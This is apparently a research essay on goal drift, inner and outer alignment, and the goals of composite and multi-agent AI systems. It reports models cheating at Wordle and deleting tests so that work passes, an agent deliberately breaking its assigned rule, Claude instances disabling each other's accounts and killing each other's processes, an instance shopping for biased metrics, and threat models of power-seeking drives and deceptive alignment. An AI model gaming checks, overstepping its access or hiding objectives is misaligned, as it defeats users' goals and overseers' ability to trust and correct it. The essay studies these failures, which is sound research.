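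*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) looked at behaviour within runs. Models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Three models cheated, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They often needed several games to discover the trick, so cheating began at different points in different runs. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The coin-tossing coder would produce roughly the same pattern, with large differences between runs and consistent behaviour after a certain point in each. However, the models may have had the goal of winning all along and only learned where to find the answers, rather than acquiring a new goal.

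### Goal drift in newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. Studies of later models have looked at goal drift, the tendency to depart from an assigned goal during a long task.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told them to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation urged them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift at each step as

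drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*₁ − *B*₂) / *B*,

where *B*₁ is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, *B*₂ is the money in shares that suit the other goal, and *B* is the total budget. A fund with 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from the goal. Several continued to depart from it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. When a thread passes from one model to another, the new model can therefore inherit a departure from the goal as well as the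 goal itself.

Drift can also have a consistent direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving them a rule and then a series of 12 programming requests, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security and the comments gave reasons to favour security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. When the rule and comments were reversed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry when security conflicted with convenience.

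These agents became less and less reliable at following the assigned rule, but more consistent in what they protected. Whether they were wrong to change course is debatable, because some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or outside auditors, and a human programmer might have taken those seriously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no standard way to distinguish drift from reasonable adaptation to new information.

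Sometimes the goal that takes over is part of the original task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching for information they have already found, and reviewers that reject work that already meets the user's request. Such a reviewer is faithfully pursuing the goal of its own role. The failure is the composite agent's, because one of its subgoals has displaced its overall goal.

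The newest models still fail at many long tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 15 models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), completed 37 of 77 tasks. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), where tasks set a numerical target, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each succeeded in three of nine attempts when the target was 100. Such totals don't show whether an agent that failed had forgotten its goal or had kept it but couldn't achieve it.

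Not every change builds up gradually. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that real coding sessions shifted Claude Sonnet 5's persona within their first tenth, and that the shift then slowly shrank. Among the models it tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted most and GPT-6 hardly at all. A developer who expects goals to wear away with time might therefore check the end of a long session and miss a change near the beginning.

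To fix drift, an engineer has to know whether the agent lost its goal or set it aside. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways of losing it. The goal may be missing from the text the agent sees later in the job, or it may still be there but the agent no longer connects it with what it refers to. In the second case, a coding agent might still have the instruction to leave one test alone but lose track of which test that is.

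*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to sort failures by cause. An engineer first repeats the relevant instruction just before the agent makes its mistake. If the mistake disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If it doesn't, the engineer gives the agent a chance to look for missing information. Only failures that persist after both steps suggest that something is wrong with the agent's values. The paper predicts that most failures on long tasks will come from losing track of instructions, but this still needs testing.

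The security experiment looks like an exception to that prediction. The rule stayed in GPT-5 mini's instructions throughout, and according to a second model that read the transcripts, GPT-5 mini explicitly planned its violations. An engineer who repeated the rule more often would probably be addressing the wrong problem, because the violations seem to come from a conflict of values rather than from forgetting the rule.

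## Inner and outer alignment of an agent built from parts

GPT-5 mini seems to have broken its efficiency rule because it ranked security higher. To change that ranking, its developers would have to know how training produced it. They may have rewarded the model for protecting security, or they may have rewarded something else and still produced this ranking. The distinction between outer and inner alignment separates these two cases. But researchers drew it for one model and one training process, and a coding assistant with a planner, a coder and a reviewer may combine several models from several training processes.

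### One training process and one learned optimizer

The distinction between inner and outer alignment comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching by comparing possible caps.

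Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for a network and keeps the ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call its scoring rule the base objective. Sometimes the network that training finds is an optimizer too. A network that learns to solve mazes, for instance, might do it by comparing several routes before it moves. It then has an objective of its own, which nobody wrote down. If *B* is the base objective, *M* the network's own objective, θ its weights and π its behaviour, then

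- training chooses the θ that maximises E[ *B*(π(θ)) ];
- the network with weights θ chooses the π that maximises E[ *M*(π, θ) ],

where E is the average over the situations that come up.

Training selects weights by the behaviour they produce, not directly by *M*. Suppose all the doors in the training mazes are red, and the network earns a point for reaching a door. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things will both score perfectly. If someone later paints the doors blue and leaves red objects in the mazes, the first network will still go to the doors, while the second will go to the red objects.

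The programmers wanted a network that finds doors and rewarded it for finding them, so there is no outer alignment problem. The red-seeker fails on inner alignment because its own objective differs from the one it was trained on. An observer who saw only the training mazes couldn't tell the two networks apart. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer can infer from a system's behaviour. They point out that even a brick has one, namely behaving exactly like a brick, but knowing this is no use, as with Dennett's lectern.

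The two formulas contain one base objective, one set of weights and one learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues use "learned optimizer" to mean the network itself, and warn readers not to imagine a small agent inside it. In a footnote, they also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and say that this needs further work. The framework therefore assumes much of what an assessor would have to establish under the coherence-first view.

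It does contain an argument for building agents from parts. Suppose training has a fixed amount of effort *P* to spend on *N* kinds of task, each of which needs its own strategy. It can tune the network for each kind in advance, or spend *f*(*x*) on producing a network that does an amount *x* of its own searching whenever it meets a task. Each kind of task then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

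Training on varied tasks favours networks that do their own searching. Suppose training has 100 units of optimization power available, and finding a network that does *x* units of its own search takes *x*² of them. The best *x* is then 1 for two kinds of task and 5 for ten. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that many narrow AI services might be less likely to contain learned optimizers than one general system. A coding assistant gets little of this benefit if its planner, coder and reviewer all run on general-purpose models.

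### Asking both questions of the parts and of the whole

Suppose three different companies trained the models behind the planner, the coder and the reviewer. Each company had its own base objective, so both alignment questions make sense for each model. The coder's developer can ask whether the company rewarded the right thing (outer alignment), and whether the coder now pursues what was rewarded or something that only correlated with it during training (inner alignment).

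The behaviour of the whole assistant depends on how its harness *H* combines the three:

π(assistant) = *H*( π(planner), π(coder), π(reviewer) ).

*H* determines what each part sees, whose turn comes next and when a job ends. If an engineer wrote it by hand and never adjusted it in response to results, no base objective selected the combined behaviour. She then has no base objective to compare with her intentions, as the outer question requires, or with whatever the assistant pursues, as the inner question requires. She can still compare what the assistant does with what she wanted. But she can't attribute a mismatch to a wrong reward, or to learning the wrong thing from a good one, because the assistant never had a reward.

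A written instruction can look like a substitute for the missing objective. If the planner writes "make every test pass" and the coder obeys by deleting a test, the instruction has failed to express what the user wanted, which resembles an outer alignment failure. But an engineer can fix a bad instruction quickly by rewriting it. The instruction also affects only the conversations that contain it, while a bad training objective changes the model's weights and so affects all its later work.

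She also can't show that the assistant is aligned by checking its parts one at a time. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that even a model trained inside one scaffold (or harness) may misbehave inside another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of individually aligned models did worse on safety goals than a single agent in most tests, and that having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Review can even do harm, as a simple calculation shows.

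### How a reviewer can multiply cheating

Suppose the coder cheats in 10% of its drafts, for example by deleting a test. The reviewer approves 90% of the cheating drafts, because they show no failing tests. It approves only 10% of the honest ones, because most of them leave the difficult test failing. The harness has the coder write new drafts until the reviewer approves one.

The probability that a draft cheats and passes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as the probability that it is honest and passes, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Half of the accepted drafts therefore cheat, although only a tenth of the coder's drafts did. This can happen without either the coder or the reviewer aiming at cheating.

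The reviewer raises the rate of cheating only when combined with retries. Without a reviewer, the assistant would hand over its first draft and cheat in 10% of jobs. With a reviewer but no retries, it would cheat in 9% of jobs, finish another 9% honestly and report the remaining 82% as unfinished. With retries, the harness requests new drafts until the reviewer accepts one, and the rate of cheating reaches 50%. An engineer could therefore prevent most of the cheating by removing either the reviewer or the retries, without changing any model.

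Allowing more retries doesn't improve the mix. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that a loop of this kind submits a correct answer within *N* attempts:

*S*(*N*) = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

Here *a* is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted at all. If honest drafts count as correct, *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.18. Within ten drafts, the loop submits something in 86% of jobs, and half of those submissions cheat. With unlimited drafts, it always submits something, but the honest share is still *a*/*s* = 0.5.

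Adding reviewers can increase the share of accepted drafts that are cheating ones. Suppose three reviewers with the same error rates judge each draft independently, and the majority decides. A cheating draft passes 97.2% of the time and an honest one only 2.8%, so about 79% of accepted drafts are cheating ones. If the extra reviewers always copy the first, the share stays at 50%. Iyengar shows that, with enough attempts, extra votes reduce the share of correct answers whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate science questions.

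The calculation also leaves out that real jobs differ in difficulty. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be hard, and a program that passed on a hard problem was more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free.

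### Whether the loop has a goal

The loop's behaviour is organised around getting the reviewer's approval, and cheating is a side effect. If cheating were the goal, the loop should find other ways to cheat when cheating becomes difficult. Suppose an engineer replaces the coder with one that cheats in only 1% of drafts. The share of accepted drafts that cheat falls from 50% to about 8%, and nothing in the loop raises it again. The loop needs 9.3 drafts on average instead of 5.6, but it still ends with an accepted draft.

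Approval seems to meet the basic definition of a goal, but the loop does less well on the test Kenton and colleagues propose, which is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. If approved drafts started to crash the user's computer, the loop would keep collecting approvals, like their thermostat with the rewired heater. On their account, the engineer and the loop together might be an agent, because she would change the loop when she heard about the crashes.

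The loop could count as a crude optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches possible drafts for one that meets a criterion written into the harness. But it isn't a learned optimizer, because an engineer wrote it. It is closer to what they call hard-coded optimization, as in chess programs whose programmers built in a search through possible moves. The engineer can read the loop's criterion in the code, so the loop can't have a hidden objective that has drifted from a training objective.

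That leaves only something like an outer fault in the loop as a whole. The harness stops when the reviewer approves, and approval is a poor proxy for an honest repair. In the reviewer, the same fault could have several causes. Its developer may have rewarded it for approving programs with no failing tests, which would be an outer failure. Or the developer may have rewarded it for finding faults, and it learned to look for failing tests because the faults in its training examples usually caused some. That would be an inner failure if the reviewer is an optimizer, and a bad habit otherwise. Or the engineer may have told the reviewer to approve anything that passes its tests, and it obeyed.

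Researchers sometimes describe loops like this one in terms borrowed from training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a single model writes essays under one prompt, grades them under another, and revises them using its own feedback. The paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between these grades and the grades that people give. Because this definition needs only two sets of grades, it applies even though the model's weights don't change while the loop runs, and whether or not the writer and the grader form one agent.

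### When accepted drafts become training data

The distinction between a side effect and a goal can disappear if developers train the coder on the loop's results. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models often build training sets by sampling many answers and keeping those that pass a check. When the check is imperfect, some wrong answers get into the training set.

Suppose a developer trains the coder to imitate the accepted drafts, and the coder learns to cheat exactly as often as they do. It began with odds of one cheating draft to nine honest ones. The reviewer is nine times as likely to pass a cheating draft, so each round of training multiplies the odds by nine:

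- after one round, the odds are 1 to 1, and the coder cheats in 50% of its drafts;
- after two rounds, they are 9 to 1, or 90%;
- after three rounds, they are 81 to 1, or about 99%.

By then, removing the reviewer would not help, because nearly every draft the user received would be a cheat. The fault began in how the parts were arranged and was then trained into the coder's weights. It also became a straightforward outer alignment failure of the coder, since training now selects for the reviewer's approval while the developer wants working software.

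The coder might still have no goal beyond producing drafts of a familiar kind. An engineer could find out with the read-only test file. Training on the loop's output would have created something for her to test, but she couldn't tell from the calculation alone what the coder has learned.

### Training the whole

Developers can also train a composite agent as a whole, which restores some of the missing comparisons. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a method for improving systems made of several components, such as language models, search tools and written prompts. It scores the final output with one global reward *R*, so the whole system has an objective. Running the entire system to test every small change would take a lot of computation, so *Optimas* also gives each component a local reward that predicts how its output will affect *R*.

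They call a local reward aligned if, whenever it scores one output of a component at least as high as another, the first output also leads to at least as much global reward on average:

*r*(*y*₁) ≥ *r*(*y*₂) implies E[ *R* | *y*₁ ] ≥ E[ *R* | *y*₂ ].

An engineer would train the coder's local reward by taking two drafts for the same job, letting the rest of the assistant finish the job several times with each, and recording which draft led to better results. Honest drafts should usually score higher if the global reward came from hidden tests of the program, but cheating drafts would score higher if it came from the reviewer's approval. In that second case, the coder's local reward would be perfectly aligned with a bad global reward.

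Local rewards also go out of date. Once the reviewer changes, a draft that used to lead to a good result may lead to a bad one, so Wu and colleagues keep updating the local rewards as components change. They accept a change only if it raises the global reward on a small set of test cases. Across five systems, including one for product recommendation and one for medical analysis, their method beat strong alternatives by an average of 11.92%. They prove that, under certain conditions, the process reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, though changing two together still might. For instance, if the coder and the reviewer both use an awkward report format, switching only one of them to a better one would make things worse.

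An assistant trained in this way has a base objective, so its engineers can ask whether the whole assistant is outer aligned. They can also ask whether each local reward still matches the global one, which isn't an issue for a single model with a single reward. The question of inner alignment is harder to apply. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, and training the whole guarantees only that the assistant has been optimised for something. Its parts may have learned habits that work well together and produce high rewards, without the assistant having any objective that it pursues in new circumstances.

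Developers sometimes train only the mechanism that connects a system's parts. Boer and Sileno describe IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a coalition of question-answering components that competed to supply the best response. A selector learned to choose among their answers using features of the question and the answers. An assessor could ask whether the selector learned to prefer correct answers or, say, confidently worded ones, without deciding whether the whole coalition was an agent.

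### Splitting the bias

The bias that Hägele and colleagues measured can come from a bad objective or from failing to learn a good one. Hägele and colleagues propose splitting it accordingly:

bias = training part + specification part.

The training part is how far the system's average behaviour departs from the training objective, and the specification part is how far that objective departs from the one the designers intended. These correspond to inner and outer alignment, except that the training part doesn't require the system to have an objective of its own.

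Suppose the designers want a coder that never cheats, but because of a flaw in their reward function, a coder would get the most reward by cheating in 30% of jobs. If the trained coder cheats in 40%, its bias of 0.4 consists of a training part of 0.1 and a specification part of 0.3. More capable coders should come closer to 30%, but better learning won't bring the rate to zero. Hägele and colleagues worry that specification errors could come to dominate as models make fewer errors of other kinds. Their experiments don't test this, because they chose tasks where they believed the training objective was close to the intended one.

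The two parts can also offset each other. A less capable coder that hasn't discovered most of the ways to cheat might cheat in only 10% of jobs. Its training part would be −0.2, which cancels most of the specification part and leaves a bias of 0.1. It would look better than its more capable successor because it hadn't learned what the reward favoured. An engineer who knew only the total bias might conclude that the reward was nearly right.

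Calculating a bias requires a target and repeated runs, but no agent. The loop ends half its jobs with a cheat, so its bias is 0.5 if the target is no cheating. The loop never had a training objective, so the engineer needs a substitute for one to split this bias into parts. The obvious candidate is the harness's rule to submit a draft once the reviewer approves it. The loop always follows this rule, so the whole 0.5 belongs to the specification part.

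The engineer gets the opposite result if she examines the reviewer alone. Suppose its instructions say to reject any draft that tampers with a test, which is what she wants, so they contain no specification error. The reviewer still passes 90% of cheating drafts, so its bias of 0.9 comes entirely from failing to follow its instructions. The same accepted cheats are a specification error for the loop but an execution error for the reviewer. Whether a fault is inner or outer therefore depends on which part of the system is being assessed.

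### Two parts that can each refuse

An untrained whole can also have preferences that fit no single objective, even if each of its parts has a perfectly clear one. Suppose an assistant is considering three ways to repair a program. One part scores them for speed and another scores them for safety:

| Option | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, a quick patch | 3 | 1 |
| *y*, a full rewrite | 1 | 3 |
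| *z*, a rewrite that reuses tested code | 2 | 4 |

The assistant changes its current plan only if both parts agree. It will move from *y* to *z*, which is better on both scores. It won't move between *x* and *y*, or between *x* and *z*, in either direction, because one part always objects.

No utility function fits these choices. If refusing to switch means that two options are equally good, *x* must have the same utility as both *y* and *z*. Then *y* and *z* would be equal too, but the assistant prefers *z*. Even so, nobody can lead it round a losing cycle like the one from deletion to more work to an honest report and back, because every switch it accepts raises both scores.

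John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* uses a committee of this kind to argue that a system can avoid wasting resources without maximising a utility function. His example is a committee choosing pizza toppings, and a financial market is a more realistic one. He also argues that a committee that acts only by unanimous agreement can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite list of options, if "no preference" means keeping the current option. Finding such preferences therefore doesn't prove that a system has separate parts.

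The unanimity rule matters more than the parts do, as a commenter pointed out and Wentworth largely accepted. If the harness added the two scores, *x* and *y* would each get 4 and *z* would get 6, which is a complete ranking. With the veto, the result depends on where the assistant starts. An assessor who always started it on the quick patch would see it keep the fastest option and might conclude that it valued speed, while one who started it on the full rewrite would see it end up with the safest option. If a job began with no plan, the preferences wouldn't determine the assistant's choice, so the engineer who wrote the default would decide it.

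An engineer can't compare "the assistant's objective" with her own in this case, because no single objective ranks all three options. She can still establish that the assistant as a whole won't change plans in a way that lowers the safety score. That guarantee depends on the veto and on the accuracy of the scores. The reviewer in the retry loop also had a veto, but it judged drafts so badly that its veto favoured cheating.

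### Whether the parts would merge

Wentworth later retracted part of his argument. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that parts with vetoes can do better by making a bargain, which turns them into a single utility maximiser. In the example, the safety part could agree to allow some moves from *y* to *x* if the speed part allows some moves from *x* to *z*. A move from *y* to *x* gains 2 points of speed and loses 2 of safety. A move from *x* to *z* loses 1 point of speed and gains 3 of safety. If both kinds of move happen equally often, each pair of moves leaves both parts 1 point better off. The assistant ends up on *x* as often as before, but on *z* more often and on *y* less.

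The parts can make the two kinds of move equally common by letting chance decide whether each concession takes effect. If both concessions take effect, the assistant ranks *z* above *x* and *x* above *y*, and a utility function fits its preferences. The general claim is that a system's parts can gain from such a contract whenever the system prefers one option to another but ranks neither against a third.

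This matters for safety because some researchers hope to use missing preferences as a safeguard. *Why Not Subagents?* was partly a response to Elliot Thornley's proposal that incomplete preferences could help get AI systems to accept being shut down. If the parts of a system tend to fill in their missing preferences, a safeguard that depends on those gaps could disappear.

The argument works only if the parts can make binding agreements and expect roughly the same opportunities in future. It also has an acknowledged difficulty, which is that the parts consider only the next move while trading but look much further ahead when they sign the contract. A planner and a reviewer that begin each job with an empty context can hardly keep a bargain from one job to the next, but an engineer, or a training process that rewards the whole, could make the bargain for them. So a composite agent may acquire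 a unified objective through training, which is a reason to repeat an assessment after training the parts together.

### An objective with its own module

In some designs, the objective is a separate part from the start. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an architecture with separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting what will happen, choosing actions and judging outcomes. One module, the Intrinsic Cost, contains the system's basic drives and gives each situation a single number for "discomfort". Later learning cannot change this module. A second module, the critic, learns to predict the number for future situations, and the system looks for actions that keep the predicted number low.

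An assessor of this system knows where to look for its objective and doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of such systems, argued that a hard technical problem remains, because nobody knows what to put in the module. LeCun's suggestions include drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. A system driven to avoid running out of power has a reason to stop people from cutting off its supply, for example by taking control of it. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as pleasure in the joy of people nearby.

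Byrnes sketches one way to build a social drive. People would rate video recordings for how happy the humans in them seem and whether those humans are praising the robot, and a network would learn to predict the ratings. The developers would then freeze this network and put it in the Intrinsic Cost. But a robot that strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip might get excellent ratings if the people were delirious and thanked it. This would be a failure of outer alignment, because the ratings were supposed to represent human welfare and here they don't, and engineers could identify the module responsible.

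Even if the Intrinsic Cost assigned the right cost to every situation once it happened, the critic might still predict a low cost for a plan that would turn out badly. Byrnes calls this an inner alignment problem, although the gap differs from the one in Hubinger and colleagues' framework. This gap is between the cost module's output and the critic's forecast of it, and engineers can measure it by comparing the forecast with the cost that follows. The critic doesn't need to be an optimizer, and engineers don't need to show that the modules form a unified agent.

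Searching for a good plan makes both problems worse. Suppose the critic rates one plan in a thousand as far better than it is. A system that tried one plan at random would rarely pick such a plan. A system that compared a thousand varied plans would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and would probably choose it because it would seem the best. The retry loop fails for much the same reason, because it generates drafts until an unreliable judge accepts one.

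*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems. More generally, a module may do more than its label describes. During training, the part that chooses actions could acquire preferences of its own, and the part that predicts the world could start to favour some outcomes over others. Separating the objective from the rest of the system makes the written objective easier to inspect, but engineers still have to check that the other parts act on it.

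### Which questions need unity

A composite agent can fail badly without having a goal, as the retry loop does, so an assessor who waited for proof of unity would miss faults that are easy to measure. But some alignment questions do depend on unity. Deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' name for scheming by a learned optimizer, requires something that preserves a hidden objective from training until there is an opportunity to act on it. One model's weights could do this even if the whole assistant doesn't, but a series of unrelated errors by different parts wouldn't count. Predicting how the whole assistant will settle new conflicts between speed and safety also requires that it trade them off in a reasonably stable way.

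| Question | Does it need a unified agent? |
|---|---|
| Did a part's training objective match its designers' intentions? | No, only a training objective for that part |
| Does a part pursue the objective it was trained on? | Not in the whole, but the part needs a coherent objective |
| Do the rules connecting the parts select the results that the engineers want? | No, only a target and a record of results |
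| How far is the whole's average result from the target? | No |
| Did the whole's training objective match its designers' intentions? | No, but someone must have trained the whole |
| Does the whole pursue the objective it was trained on? | Yes, and someone must have trained the whole |
| Is something hiding an objective until it can act on it? | Yes, in whatever is doing the hiding |
| How will the whole trade off speed and safety in a new case? | Yes, or at least a stable rule for settling conflicts between parts |

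## Goals of groups of AI agents

A stable rule for settling conflicts can make a team's choices predictable, but the team may then act on a view that most of its members reject. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) accepts that it still matters whether a single model behaves well, but thinks this question is too narrow once agents routinely interact. An assessor could test every member of a team separately, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the team will do.

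### Three reviewers and a release

Suppose the coding assistant now has three reviewers, who decide whether to release a bug fix. They agree to release it only if it removes the bug and breaks nothing else. Each has looked at different parts of the program, so their opinions differ:

| | Removes the bug? | Breaks nothing else? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
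| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the team, by majority vote, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is central to the theory of group agency in Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*.

The contradiction is fairly common when opinions vary. If each reviewer is equally likely to answer yes or no to each premise, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers (about 9%) produce it. In a very large group, this share approaches 25%. Copies of one model that read the same text will mostly vote alike and avoid the problem, but then they are little better than one reviewer.

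List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it has to accept any consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A team that wants consistent views has to give up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then it would release the fix although two of the three reviewers are against it. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would hold the fix back, but it couldn't justify this by rejecting either premise, because a majority accepts each. It could also vote on the questions in order and let earlier answers bind later ones. If it voted on the release first and the bug second, it would have to conclude that the fix breaks something, which only B believes.

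The rule also affects how cautious the team is. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the team votes on the premises, it will release 80% of good fixes and 9% of fixes that remove the bug but break something else. If the same reviewers vote on the conclusion, the figures are 70% and 7%. Voting on the conclusion therefore makes the team rank safety a little higher relative to finishing work, although its members are the same.

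If the team also votes on a third premise, such as whether the fix is properly documented, it can release a fix that all three reviewers would have held back. This happens when each reviewer rejects a different premise, so that each premise passes by two votes to one. If an assessor asked the reviewers whether to release the fix, all three would say no. But she could have predicted the release by asking them about the premises and reading the voting rule in the harness. Testing the members reveals what this team will do if the test covers the questions they vote on and the assessor knows how the team combines their answers.

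### When a group counts as an agent

A group of AI agents can have a consistent opinion about a bug fix without having a goal. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. Many collections do surprising things without meeting these conditions. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents, List describes a study in which Nicholas Miller constructed an "aggregate student" by taking the most popular answer to every question in a multiple-choice exam. The aggregate student did much better than the average real student, but pooling the answers didn't give it the goal of passing.

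List argues that some groups are real agents. If we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it has them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and some theorists of international relations do the same with states. Workers on strike act together and may share intentions, but they don't count as a group agent because we can still explain their behaviour by what each of them wants.

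For List, a group can have goals even if its members disagree, as long as attributing goals to the whole remains indispensable. A company's board members may fight for years over its direction while the company continues to behave like a profit-seeking firm. List's requirement is weaker than the one in the usual picture of a team, whose members work toward a common end.

Boer and Sileno observe that a central program directs the workflow in many systems of AI agents. If a script determines when each of three models runs and how their outputs are used, the script is the obvious place to look for the group's goal.

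### Wholes and parts that shape each other

The people who make up List's firms have goals of their own. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit is interested in systems like this, where it is useful to apply Dennett's intentional stance to both the whole and its parts. Each layer can have goals about the other. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal because loyalty helps it achieve its other goals. Kulveit also wants to describe cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. In the same way, some people seem to suppress many of their motives instead of reconciling them.

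Kulveit believes this subject lacks the mathematics it needs, much as the study of conflict did before game theory. A good theory would use the same kind of object at every level, so that an agent made of agents could itself be part of a larger agent. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't do this, because a contract isn't an agent. Active inference, which describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, comes closer.

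A commenter on the essay offered what they called an extremely simplistic model of collective intent, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and desires would make it the single best choice available. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each toss can be intentional, since a player who expects an opponent to anticipate any fixed choice does best by tossing. But the pair can't have intended both tosses. Two tosses make each of the four possible results equally likely, so their value to the pair is the average of the four. The pair could have directly chosen the best of the four, which is worth at least as much as the average, so tossing both coins is never their single best choice.

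The model can rule out a collective goal in some cases, but it makes finding one much too easy. If one player picks heads and the other picks tails, we can use it to say that the pair wanted exactly that result, even if the two have never heard of each other.

Influence can run both ways, as it did when Anthropic told three Claude instances to rewrite one program in three different languages. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these truces, the instances agreed to hold a contest for the best-performing version, and the losers gave up their users' assignments.

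The procedure changed what its members were trying to do. The instance assigned to the language Rust had also shaped the procedure by looking for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning not to be seen as "metric shopping". An assessor who gave any of these instances the same assignment without rivals would have learned little about how readily the instance would abandon it.

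### Biases that appear in company

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for preferences that arise only in groups. They had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two copies chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing them if not. Each copy could see its last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the whole population ended up using one letter, and with three of them this happened within 15 rounds.

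Any of the ten letters would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some far more often than others. In some models, the habits of individual copies explain part of this. When copies could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with "A" and the population settled on it. But in the game with ten letters, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, and their populations still favoured particular letters.

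To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters and followed the copies' choices step by step. In one case, with the letters M and Q, a copy that matched its partner in the first game kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. The copies treated the two letters equally at this point, but by the third game they favored M. After two failures with the letters in one order, a copy chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the copies treated the letters alike.

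The collective bias was therefore in the members, but it showed only in how they responded to certain histories. Testing a copy with an empty memory would miss it. An assessor could find it without running a population by giving a single copy many invented histories, if she knew which ones to try. She could try every history in a game with two letters and a short memory, but for a team that has worked on a program for a week, she would probably have to run the team to find out which histories its members encounter.

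Conversation can change moral judgements too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, models rated the act as more acceptable after discussion. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8 (a log-odds effect of 0.594). For example, a model that gave a rating of 5 or more 30% of the time alone would do so about 44% of the time in a group. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

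All six models became more willing to endorse harming someone when they were in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Human groups shift the same way, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found instead that some models gave less weight to moral rules, while others became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. A developer who measured a model's ethics only in separate conversations would underestimate how willing a committee of its copies is to endorse harm. But the members' own ratings changed, so the result doesn't show that the committee had a goal in addition to theirs.

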